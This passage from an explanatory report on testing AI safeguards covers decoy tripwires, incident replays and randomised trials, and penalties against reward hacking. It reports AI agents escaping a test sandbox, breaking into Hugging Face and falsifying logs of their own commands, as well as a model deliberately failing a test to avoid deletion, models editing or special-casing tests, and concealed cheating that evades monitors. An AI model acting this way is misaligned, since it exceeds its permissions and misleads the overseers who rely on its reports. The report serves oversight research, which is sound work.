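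Regular drills could keep reviewers in practice, as the fake guns do for screeners. If a team reviews 50 cases a week and almost none are real attacks, adding five planted attacks would mean that about one case in eleven should raise an alarm. The drills take time and probably cause extra false alarms. Reviewers might also dismiss a real attack as another drill. To prevent this, the company should have them respond to every case as if it were real, and wait until they have acted to tell them it was planted. Someone who knows about the drill has to be on hand to stop the response before it disrupts anything important.

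### Fake keys and forbidden limits

A tripwire sets off an alarm when anyone touches a decoy, for example by using a fake key or opening a fake file. It avoids some of these losses because its alarms need much less sorting. The monitor has to check a million ordinary tasks a year, but those tasks almost never touch the decoy, so the tripwire has few chances to raise a false alarm.

In a year with one intrusion, only 0.08% of the monitor's alarms are real. Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of touching the decoy key, and harmless programs touch it twice a year. About 13% of the decoy's alarms are then real. The decoy catches far fewer intrusions than the monitor, but each of its alarms is about 160 times as likely to be real.

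With so few false alarms, the company can let the tripwire cut off the key's user automatically, without waiting for a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that partly works this way. A classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The internet check resembles a simple tripwire, because a sealed environment should never have internet access. Deciding what counts as aggressive probing takes judgement, so that check can be wrong in the same ways as any other monitor.

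The low false-alarm rate depends on harmless agents not touching the decoy. In Ghifiardi's experiment, a harmless agent used a fake key even though it had the correct one. The company should run its normal tasks with the decoy in place and see what touches it before allowing the decoy to cut anyone off. The false-alarm rate is one of the few things about a tripwire that a benign evaluation can measure.

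The absence of alarms from a decoy key is evidence of safety only if someone has checked that the alarm works. The key may have expired, so that the server rejects it without raising the alarm. The alarm may go to the inbox of someone who has left the company, or an update may have stopped the server from recording failed logins. None of these faults affects normal work. To test the alarm, someone can use the decoy key from an ordinary agent session, without warning the people on duty, and time how long they take to respond.

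That test shows that the alarm works when someone touches the key, but an intruder may never find it. To estimate how often intruders would find it, the company needs a red team that doesn't know where the decoys are. If the team touches the key in 30% of its attempts and the alarm works 95% of the time, about seven in ten intrusions will cause no alarm. Adding decoys helps if they lie on different routes, but five in the same folder might catch no more intrusions than one. Five decoys that an intruder finds independently, each with a 30% chance, would catch 83% of intrusions if every alarm worked.

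### When the test looks like a test

All these methods assume that the monitor, the reviewers and the agent treat a planted incident like a real one. Pistillo and colleagues think that planted flaws probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The choice of test attacks can also make a monitor look more reliable than it is.

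AI models have become good at recognising tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned that it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on models to mention their suspicions would therefore miss most of them. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes real use for a test, because a model that called every conversation a test would score 100%.

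Models sometimes act on what they infer about a test. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test. Pistillo and colleagues report a related problem from 2026, when standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

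How much evaluation awareness matters depends on whether the test targets the agent or the monitor. If the company waits to see whether its agent will misbehave, an agent that recognises the test can behave well and leave the monitor with nothing to catch. The agent's behaviour no longer matters if the company writes the attack itself and gives the transcript to the monitor. O'Brien therefore considers evaluation awareness much less central to tests of oversight than to tests of a model's own tendencies. But the monitor is usually a model too, and it may flag a synthetic attack because the transcript looks artificial.

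The company can check for this by planting harmless transcripts made the same way as the attacks. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of the synthetic attacks, 40% of the synthetic harmless transcripts, and 0.1% of real harmless sessions. The monitor is reacting partly to the artificial style, and would probably catch fewer than 95% of real attacks. Inserting the attacks into real transcripts, as Apollo Research did, should reduce the difference. The company can also give the same mixture to its human reviewers and ask them to guess which cases are planted. If they do much better than chance, the company needs better imitations before it can trust the reviewers' detection rate.

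## Evidence from real incidents and randomised trials

A company that has the record of a real attack can replay it to test a safeguard that was missing at the time, without worrying about whether a planted attack looks realistic. The tester gives the safeguard the events in order, with only the information it would have had at each moment, and notes when it first raises an alarm. The time between that alarm and the damage is the warning the company would have had.

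Suppose the coding agent deletes a production database, and a replay shows that a new monitor would have raised an alarm 20 minutes before the deletion. If staff need 30 minutes to respond, the monitor would have detected the incident but not prevented the loss. The company should also replay ordinary sessions from the same period to check for false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every incident.

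### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most detailed public example comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from a very persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

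OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because a model that is blocked from hacking can't show how well it hacks. The agents also ran without the products' standing instructions and without the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents got out, and several warnings came before the break-in:

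| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a shared server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
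| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | The test continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The test continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected agents misusing OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

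The agents were trying to cheat on the test when they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they traded passwords and methods.

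On 27 June the detector worked and a person investigated. The responders discovered that the agents were using the shared server as a message board and as a route to other machines. They still let the test continue, and the break-in happened two weeks later. OpenAI acted on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The agents built a new message board on 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

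### What OpenAI's replays found

OpenAI later examined whether its other safeguards would have helped. It ran the reviewing model from its coding product, Codex, on records of agents involved in the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

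A third result comes from rerunning the test instead of replaying the record. OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often agents compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. Using Codex's standing instructions and surrounding software, instead of the simpler instructions used for testing research models, could cut the rate by more than 99%. Unlike a replay, a rerun shows how agents behave under a safeguard, but the circumstances may differ from those of the original incident. The model may differ too, since OpenAI shut down the main model on 25 July and doesn't say which models it used for the new evaluation.

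These results are good evidence that the agents' behaviour was recognisable. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

One reason is that OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when its staff knew what the agents had done. If they used these records to improve the monitor, replaying the same records could overstate how well it would detect a new incident. A fairer test would use an incident that nobody had consulted while building the monitor. OpenAI also assessed its own safeguards, and it did not publish how many records it replayed or what share of actions it meant by "most".

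The missing false-alarm rate matters even more, because responders who have seen many false alarms might treat a real alarm as they treated the one on 27 June. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the Codex instructions lower the agents' scores on their assigned hacking tasks. If the drop is large, the test can't measure full capability with the instructions in place, and the original reason for leaving them out still applies.

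A replay is also reliable only up to the point where the safeguard would first have changed something, because the record contains what the agents did when nothing blocked them. If the reviewer had blocked an action, the agents would probably have tried another, and the record can't show whether the reviewer would have caught that one.

Having many agents makes this problem worse. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, and the reviewer independently misses 20% of attempts at each step. A single agent that tries each step once has a 0.03% chance of completing all five. If 700 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20%. If they share what they learn, one agent's success at a step lets all of them move on to the next, and the group will almost certainly complete all five. Somebody would therefore have had to respond to the flags by stopping the whole test, because blocking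 most dangerous actions would not have been enough.

A day's warning would have been enough if staff had responded as they did on 19 July, when they began to stop the test about five and a half hours after the alert, but useless if they had responded as they did on 27 June. Even during the 19 July delay, agents read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI has since changed the rule and now expects teams paged about a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change may matter more than the better monitor, but no replay can test it, because the record doesn't show what people would have decided under a different rule.

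Before this incident, OpenAI had monitored for months without an alert at the highest level, but it had concentrated on coding agents used by its staff. It paid less attention to research runs, where the incident happened.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

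The investigators found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and none tried to alert anyone. These findings support OpenAI's claim that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have had plenty to flag.

METR did not check the replays, though. The agreed scope did not cover whether safeguards worked, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. They say only that the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But those classifiers block hacking, so OpenAI could not have run the hacking test with them on. The replays of the reviewer and the monitor are more relevant, because a company could use both safeguards during such a test.

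The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own commands or the results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, though the two statements may refer to different logs. A company that plans to replay incidents should still keep a record that its agents cannot alter, since a monitor that reads a false record may miss the attack.

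The amount of evidence also limited the investigation. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found that these agents made errors and sometimes described misconduct too charitably. The researchers' account is a useful check on what the agents under investigation did, but its counts are estimates.

### A check that did not exist

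METR also found that a safeguard can change behaviour without catching anyone. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without doing the task. Many believed they couldn't use these answers because a grader would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. OpenAI had no such grader, and as far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

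Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in learning about the grader or gaining access to it. The imagined check discouraged an easy form of cheating, but it also gave the agents a reason to join the attack, which was far worse.

None of the methods described so far would measure deterrence. Suppose that a company without a monitor would suffer ten data thefts a year. Once people know about the monitor, they make only two attempts a year, and the monitor stops 80% of those. On average, thefts fall from ten a year to 0.4, so the monitor prevents 9.6. Its log records only 1.6 of these, because nobody attempted the other eight.

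A paired test also misses these eight, because the testers attack whether or not the monitor is on. A replay misses them because an attempt that never happened leaves no record. Measuring deterrence requires comparing people or agents who expect monitoring with others who don't. The best way to ensure that the two groups differ only in that expectation is to assign them at random.

### Audits of Indonesian roads

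In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken ran a trial of this kind in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money, typically about $8,800. Normally, a village's project had a 4% chance of a government audit. Some villages, chosen at random, were told before construction began that an audit was certain.

Olken couldn't use the auditors' findings to compare the groups, since there were few audits in the other villages. Instead, he sent engineers to dig ten holes in each road in both groups and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while survey teams checked local prices and wages. He used these to estimate what each road should have cost, and subtracted that from what the village said it had spent to get the missing money. Because builders always lose some material, he also built four short test roads to measure normal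 losses.

The share of road spending that went missing was 27.7% in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit for certain, a drop of 8.5 percentage points, or almost a third. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 17 points (p = 0.058). When Olken included smaller works such as drains and walls, the drop was 9.1 points and the evidence was stronger (p = 0.034). One way of analysing the roads alone gave a drop of only 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

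The timing suggests that the threat of an audit caused most of the reduction. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits. In each participating district, auditors had visited one randomly chosen village during construction to show that the threat was real. Olken found no significant difference between those villages and the ones not yet audited, so the reduction probably didn't come from auditors correcting problems on the spot.

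The prospect of an audit seems to have reduced theft, even though what the auditors caught was unimpressive. They reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and few would have supported a prosecution. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. Olken estimated that the audits produced a net benefit of about $250 per village after costs of about $500.

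The audits may also have moved some corruption into hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road (the average for all households was 30%). Olken considers whether officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work well, but he finds more support for favouritism. The imagined ExploitGym grader had a similar but more harmful side effect. A trial of a monitor should therefore also measure misconduct that the monitor does not check.

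Olken tested a second safeguard in the same villages. He sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in some villages he included anonymous comment forms. On average, neither version had a measurable effect on total missing money. In *Monitoring Corruption*, a follow-up to Olken's experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that the villagers' monitoring reduced missing money where there was no audit, but not where there was one. They argue that people put less effort into monitoring when they think somebody else is doing it. An AI filter that duplicates a working monitor can likewise look useless while that monitor is in place.

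### Audits of Danish taxpayers

A larger experiment shows where the threat of an audit makes a difference. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of Danish taxpayers. The sample included 42,784 people, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. In the first year, tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, the researchers sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning them either that they would certainly be audited or that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

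The audits in the first year measured how much people cheated. Tax authorities usually audit returns that look suspicious, so their results are a poor guide to how much everyone else cheats. The researchers audited people at random, which let them estimate the rate for the whole population, apart from cheating that even a thorough audit misses. The company with the coding agent could likewise have people review a random sample of sessions, including those the monitor did not flag. If the misconduct is common enough to turn up in the sample, the company could estimate how often it happens.

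Kleven and colleagues found substantial evasion on income that taxpayers report themselves, but almost none on income that employers, banks and others report directly to the tax authority. The earlier audits and the warning letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected the income that others had already reported. People had little opportunity to cheat on income the authority already knew about, so there was almost no evasion for a threat to deter.

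The same distinction applies to the coding agent. If the agent has no access to the production database, a warning that someone is watching the database adds little. A trial that covered only actions against such well-protected systems would show no deterrence, even if the monitor discouraged misuse of everything the agent could reach. An average over all actions would be nearly as misleading if most of them targeted well-protected systems.

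### Phishing training that barely helped

A randomised trial can also show that a safeguard does very little. Many employers train staff to recognise phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. The study ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Some employees who fell for an email received training on the spot, while a control group received none. The trained groups' failure rate was only about 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Most people spent very little time on the training material, which may explain the small effect.

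Whether a 1.7-point reduction justifies the training depends on how attackers work. If 10% of untrained employees and 8.3% of trained ones fall for an email, training prevents 17 mistakes on average when an attacker sends it to 1,000 people. But if the attacker needs only one password and the employees respond independently, the chance of getting one is practically 100% in both cases. Training would then reduce the number of passwords to reset, but it wouldn't keep the attacker out.

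The trial compared employees with and without training, but both groups received simulated phishing emails. It therefore doesn't show whether expecting these emails makes people more careful. To measure that, an employer would need a group that received no simulated emails, and another way to find out how often its members fell for real ones. The result is evidence against this kind of training, but much weaker evidence about the effect of sending simulated emails.

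### Trials for AI agents

The company could run a similar trial on misconduct that happens often enough to measure. Suppose its coding agent changes files outside its task in 2% of sessions, and the company wants to know whether telling the agent about the monitor reduces this. It would need about 7,300 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 1.4%, which is roughly the proportional reduction that Olken found. An agent that does a million tasks a year would complete the sessions for both groups in less than a week.

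The company must measure misconduct the same way in both groups, as Olken's engineers did. It could compare the files before and after every session and have reviewers judge the changes without knowing which group they came from. Counting the monitor's alarms would not be adequate, because the count depends on both how much misconduct happens and how much of it the monitor catches. The company can measure deterrence alone by running the monitor on both groups and telling only one group about it.

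The groups must also not influence each other. Olken assigned all the participating villages in a district to the same group, because officials who heard about audits in a neighbouring village might expect one too. Employees who use coding agents also talk to each other, so a trial of whether monitoring deters people should assign whole teams to the same group. The agents in ExploitGym were supposed to be isolated, but more than a thousand of them exchanged messages. If agents in such a trial did the same, the company could not treat their sessions as independent and would need many more than 7,300 sessions in each group.

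### Incidents too rare to test

A trial becomes impractical when the outcome is rare, such as the loss of a production database. At the monitor's break-even rate, 1.75% of unmonitored companies and 0.35% of monitored ones suffer this loss each year. Researchers would need about 830 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference within a year, and they would have to let about 14 of the unmonitored companies lose $5 million each. If the loss happened once in 10,000 company-years, they would need more than 100,000 companies in each group. For a catastrophe that harms everyone, there could be no unaffected comparison group.

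Replaying a single incident can show whether a safeguard would have caught it, but is weak evidence about the next one. A safeguard that catches the only serious incident on record could still have a true detection rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared methods and mostly came from one model, so they can't be counted as 700 separate incidents. The choice of incidents also biases replays against the safeguards that were already in place, because it includes the break-ins they failed to stop but may leave out the attacks they stopped.

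A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no record to replay, so the nearest substitute is the record of a smaller incident that could have become worse, such as the unauthorised internet access at OpenAI on 26 May. Replaying that record immediately would have shown, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, whether any monitor would have paged someone. Companies can collect many more records of small incidents than of disasters, but they have to assume that a safeguard that catches the small incidents will also catch the large one.

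## Penalties for gaming the score

Developers can also address an agent's misconduct during training with an anti-gaming penalty, which takes away the reward for cheating. Ordinary tests can make such a penalty look worse than a monitor, because a penalty that works perfectly can lower the benchmark score by many points, while a good monitor may not lower it at all.

### Twenty points that were never real

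Suppose the company's benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them have no honest solution because their tests contradict the instructions. The agent solves the other 80 and cheats on these 20, for example with code that recognises the test and returns the answer it expects, so it scores 100. The company then trains the agent with a penalty that stops all the cheating. The score falls to 80, although the agent still solves as many tasks as before. The engineer sees a loss of 20 tasks, and an automatic search for the highest score would set the penalty to zero.

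To see this, the company has to rescore both agents and count only the tasks they really solved:

| Agent | Tests passed | Tasks really solved | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Penalty that works | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Penalty that also makes the agent too cautious | 77 | 77 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent gives up on three tasks it could have solved, so the penalty reduces the number of tasks it really solves by three, although the raw scores differ by 23. Rescoring can even turn an apparent loss into a gain. If the unpenalised agent had also cheated on ten solvable tasks to save effort, it would really have solved only 70, and a penalty that made it do the work would have raised that to 80.

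The company needs a check that the agent can't read or change. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives each task two scorers. One is in the agent's workspace, where the agent can read it and sometimes edit it. The other runs in an isolated container and recomputes the result on data the agent never had.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for cheating sometimes attempted it. Its staff read transcripts by hand so that cheating does not inflate the published results. The Institute says that this manual review slows evaluations and that, in the worst case, cheating can invalidate them entirely. It adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

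### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, so no one has to judge whether it earned its pass, as they would on an ordinary task. They took programming problems from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and the more complex SWE-bench, and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4, the "one-off" version of the task has a test that expects 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the test for 4 and adds another for 5. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so an honest agent scores zero.

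GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the one-off tasks made from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks made from LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote an object that returned equal when compared with anything, or code that counted the test's calls and gave a different answer on the second.

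The benchmark also shows when a change raises both the honest score and the cheating rate. Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. A team that ran only the original tasks would have seen the improvement and missed the increase in cheating.

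Zhong and colleagues tested several remedies on the original and conflicting tasks. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero but made the agents worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided this loss and prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still write code to fit a particular test. When agents could stop and ask for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, with a relatively small loss on the original tasks. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

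*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the benchmark's changes had broken their test files. Even code written only to fit the tests can't pass a test file that doesn't run, so including these tasks would probably make cheating look rarer than it is.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the LiveCodeBench version on three Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 21.7% of 180 attempts, the larger Opus 5.5 in 2.8%, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 in 1.7%. The UK AI Security Institute found no clear trend with capability either. Sonnet's result shows that at least one recent Claude model still has the cheating problem that users had reported in earlier ones, although *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concluded from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer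 do.

Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced Sonnet's cheating. On the same 60 tasks, the number of cheats fell from 22 to 8 when Ghosh told it that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, to 6 when he added "This session is recorded.", and to 1 when he forbade special-casing the tests. The number of honest passes on the original tasks did not change. Other tests suggest that instructions are not always this effective. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating rates from 20.8% to 76.1% across seven agents. Adding a rule about valid methods lowered the average rate by only about six percentage points.

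Agents can cheat more often in teams than alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna programming problems with one faulty test. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

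Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that the test would accept. A benchmark that counts passed tests would record each of these cases as a failure.

Impossible tasks measure only what an agent does when honest work can't succeed. For solvable tasks, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants weaknesses in 89 coding environments, and software automatically detects when an agent cheats by using one.

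### When concealment pays

So far the penalty in the example has stopped all the cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, asks when a penalty stops cheating and when it only makes the cheating harder to see. He models an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more frequent.

A completed task earns a reward of 1. On a task it can't solve, the agent can cheat overtly (for example, by rewriting the tests), cheat in a concealed way (for example, by writing code tailored to pass them), or give up. Hochberg counts cheating as concealed if the monitor detects it less often than overt cheating, even if the agent didn't intend to hide anything.

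The monitor detects overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with the lower probability d_K. Cheating reduces the agent's payoff by k, and concealing it reduces the payoff by a further c, both in the same units as the reward. The penalty removes the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, so the expected reward falls from 1 to 1 − d_O for overt cheating and to 1 − d_K for concealed cheating.

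Suppose the monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and both costs are 0.05. On an unsolvable task the agent can expect:

| Action | Payoff without the penalty | In the example | Payoff with the penalty | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt cheating | 1 − k | 0.95 | 1 − d_O − k | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − k − c | 0.90 | 1 − d_K − k − c | 0.60 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

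Without the penalty, concealment is a waste of effort. With it, concealed cheating pays more than overt cheating if 1 − d_K − k − c is greater than 1 − d_O − k, which simplifies to

d_O − d_K > c

Concealment is therefore worthwhile when the drop in the chance of detection is larger than the downside of concealing. Here the drop is 0.6 and the downside is 0.05.

The penalty removes both kinds of cheating only if each pays less than giving up:

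d_O > 1 − k and d_K > 1 − k − c

When cheating takes little effort, a penalty on unsolvable tasks works only with a nearly perfect monitor. In the example, the monitor would have to detect more than 95% of overt cheating and more than 90% of concealed cheating.

Before the penalty, the agent cheats overtly on all 20 unsolvable tasks, and the monitor flags 18. After enough training with the penalty, it conceals its cheating on the same 20 tasks, and the monitor flags 6. The company's dashboard would show detected cheating down by two-thirds, although the agent cheats as often as before. If the company deducts detected cheats from the benchmark score, the score rises from 82 to 94, and the agent seems to have become more honest and more skilled.

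The penalty may work at first, because concealed cheating starts out rare. In Hochberg's main model, the ratio of concealed to overt cheating grows exponentially. If overt cheating starts out 10,000 times as common as concealed cheating, concealed cheating takes only twice as long to overtake it as it would if overt cheating started out 100 times as common. In simulated neural networks, concealed cheating took much longer to take over. When Hochberg started it at a frequency of 0.1%, it had still not taken over in 7 of 20 runs after 20,000 updates. Whether a real training run lasts long enough for concealed cheating to take over may therefore depend on the training method.

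The penalty also does some good in this example. Suppose honest work on a solvable task reduces the agent's payoff by 0.04, to 0.96. If the agent thinks a task has a probability w of being unsolvable, its expected payoff from honest work is 0.96 × (1 − w). Without the penalty, overt cheating has a higher expected payoff once w exceeds about 1%. With the penalty, the agent works honestly until w reaches 37.5%, where honest work and concealed cheating both have an expected payoff of 0.60. The agent therefore attempts many doubtful tasks that it would otherwise have cheated on, and solves some of them. It still cheats, but conceals it, on the tasks it considers most likely to be impossible.

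Concealed cheating would earn less than giving up if each detected cheat carried a fine of more than twice the reward, on top of the lost reward. If the monitor also flagged 5% of honest work, the fine would have to exceed 2.4 times the reward, and honest work would lose an average of 0.17 of a reward per task. The company also can't calculate the fine without knowing d_K, and it can't tell from the monitor's flags how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

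### Removing the reward or paying for honest reports

Developers can instead repair the flaw that rewarded cheating by making the tests read-only, scoring the code with hidden tests, and removing the impossible tasks. Overt cheating then yields −0.05 and concealed cheating −0.10, whether or not anyone detects them, so giving up is better than either. This is the most reliable of Hochberg's remedies because it doesn't depend on the monitor's detection rate. But developers have to find the flaws first, and they usually find the ones that their monitors reveal.

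Another option is to keep the penalty and reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, this reward has to exceed 0.60, which is what the agent could get from concealed cheating. If the reward is 0.70, the agent will report a task it is sure is impossible, but it will also report any task with more than a 27% chance of being impossible, including some it could have solved.

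The company can discourage this by checking a random share of the reports and paying nothing for false ones. If it checks 23% of them, the agent works honestly on tasks with up to a 37.5% chance of being impossible, the same limit as before, and reports the rest. Checking every report would be worse, because the agent would be so likely to lose the payment for reporting tasks with a 37.5% to 86% chance of being impossible that it would go back to concealed cheating on them. The right share to check again depends on d_K.

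The order of the changes also matters. Hochberg simulated a single network that learned from solvable and unsolvable tasks together. When he introduced the reward for reporting and the penalty at the same time, 50 of 100 runs still ended in concealed cheating. When the reward was in place from the start, 98 of 100 ended in honest reports. He suggests that training on solvable tasks, where a report is false and is rewarded less than honest work, had made the network less likely to report anything.

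GPT-5 cheated less when it could ask for a person, which suggests that some models will report impossible tasks if they can. That experiment changed the agent's instructions and not its training, so it doesn't test Hochberg's reward. OpenAI announced something closer to that reward after the break-in at Hugging Face, when it said its graders would also reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

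A company shouldn't count on agents to volunteer this information. Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case in the code in any of 52 cases before they were asked. When Ghosh asked for a final report after each of 55 cheats, every report named it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models it tested about their attempts to cheat, they did not consistently acknowledge them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. The Institute was asking about hacking outside the limits of a task, which is easier to misunderstand than a hard-coded answer.

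### A monitor kept out of training

If flags fall after a penalty, the company needs to know whether the cheating stopped. Hochberg proposes running a second monitor that nobody has used in training or in choosing between versions of the agent. He calls the comparison a divergence test. It works if the second monitor is better at detecting concealed cheating and equally good at detecting overt cheating. If d′_K is its detection rate for concealed cheating and κ is the share of sessions that contain such cheating, the expected difference between the shares of sessions the two monitors flag is

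(d′_K − d_K) × κ

Suppose the second monitor detects 80% of concealed cheating. If 20 of every 100 sessions contain concealed cheating, the training monitor flags 6 and the second monitor flags 16. If the penalty had stopped the cheating, neither would flag any. By Hochberg's approximation, the company would need to run both monitors on about 80 randomly chosen sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 770 if only 2% of sessions contained concealed cheating.

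The formula assumes that neither monitor flags honest sessions. In practice, one may raise more false alarms than the other, and the two would then disagree even without any cheating. The company can measure these error rates first. Any pass on an impossible task is a cheat, so the company can use such passes to measure how often each monitor misses cheating, without relying on human judgement. It can measure false-alarm rates on sessions that reviewers have found honest.

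Monitors differ greatly on such tasks. Ghosh's AI judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the agent's recorded actions caught 27. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench ones. One monitor accepted an agent's excuse that its change preserved "backward compatibility". In the example, the penalty removes concealed cheating only if the detection rate is above 90%. Only Ghosh's judge exceeded that rate, and it was tested only on plain cheats and some scripted disguises.

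Agreement between two monitors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may miss the same cheating. Hochberg cites an experiment in which models trained to evade one probe (a detector that reads a model's internal calculations) also evaded some probes not used in training. The second monitor should therefore rely on different evidence from the first. If the training monitor reads the agent's code, the second could be a probe like those in Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which detect an internal signal that accompanies this kind of cheating.

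An agent that recognises the test can defeat it. Hochberg recalls an older experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The biologist Charles Ofria tested them in a separate environment and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying while in it. He contained them only when he tracked how fast each family line reproduced outside the test.

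### What happened when researchers trained against a monitor

The best-known example of concealment is in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, by Baker and colleagues (2025). They gave coding tasks to a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, and trained it with a penalty whenever a second model flagged cheating in that reasoning. According to Hochberg's account, limited training like this made the model more capable and better behaved. After prolonged training, it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intent to cheat.

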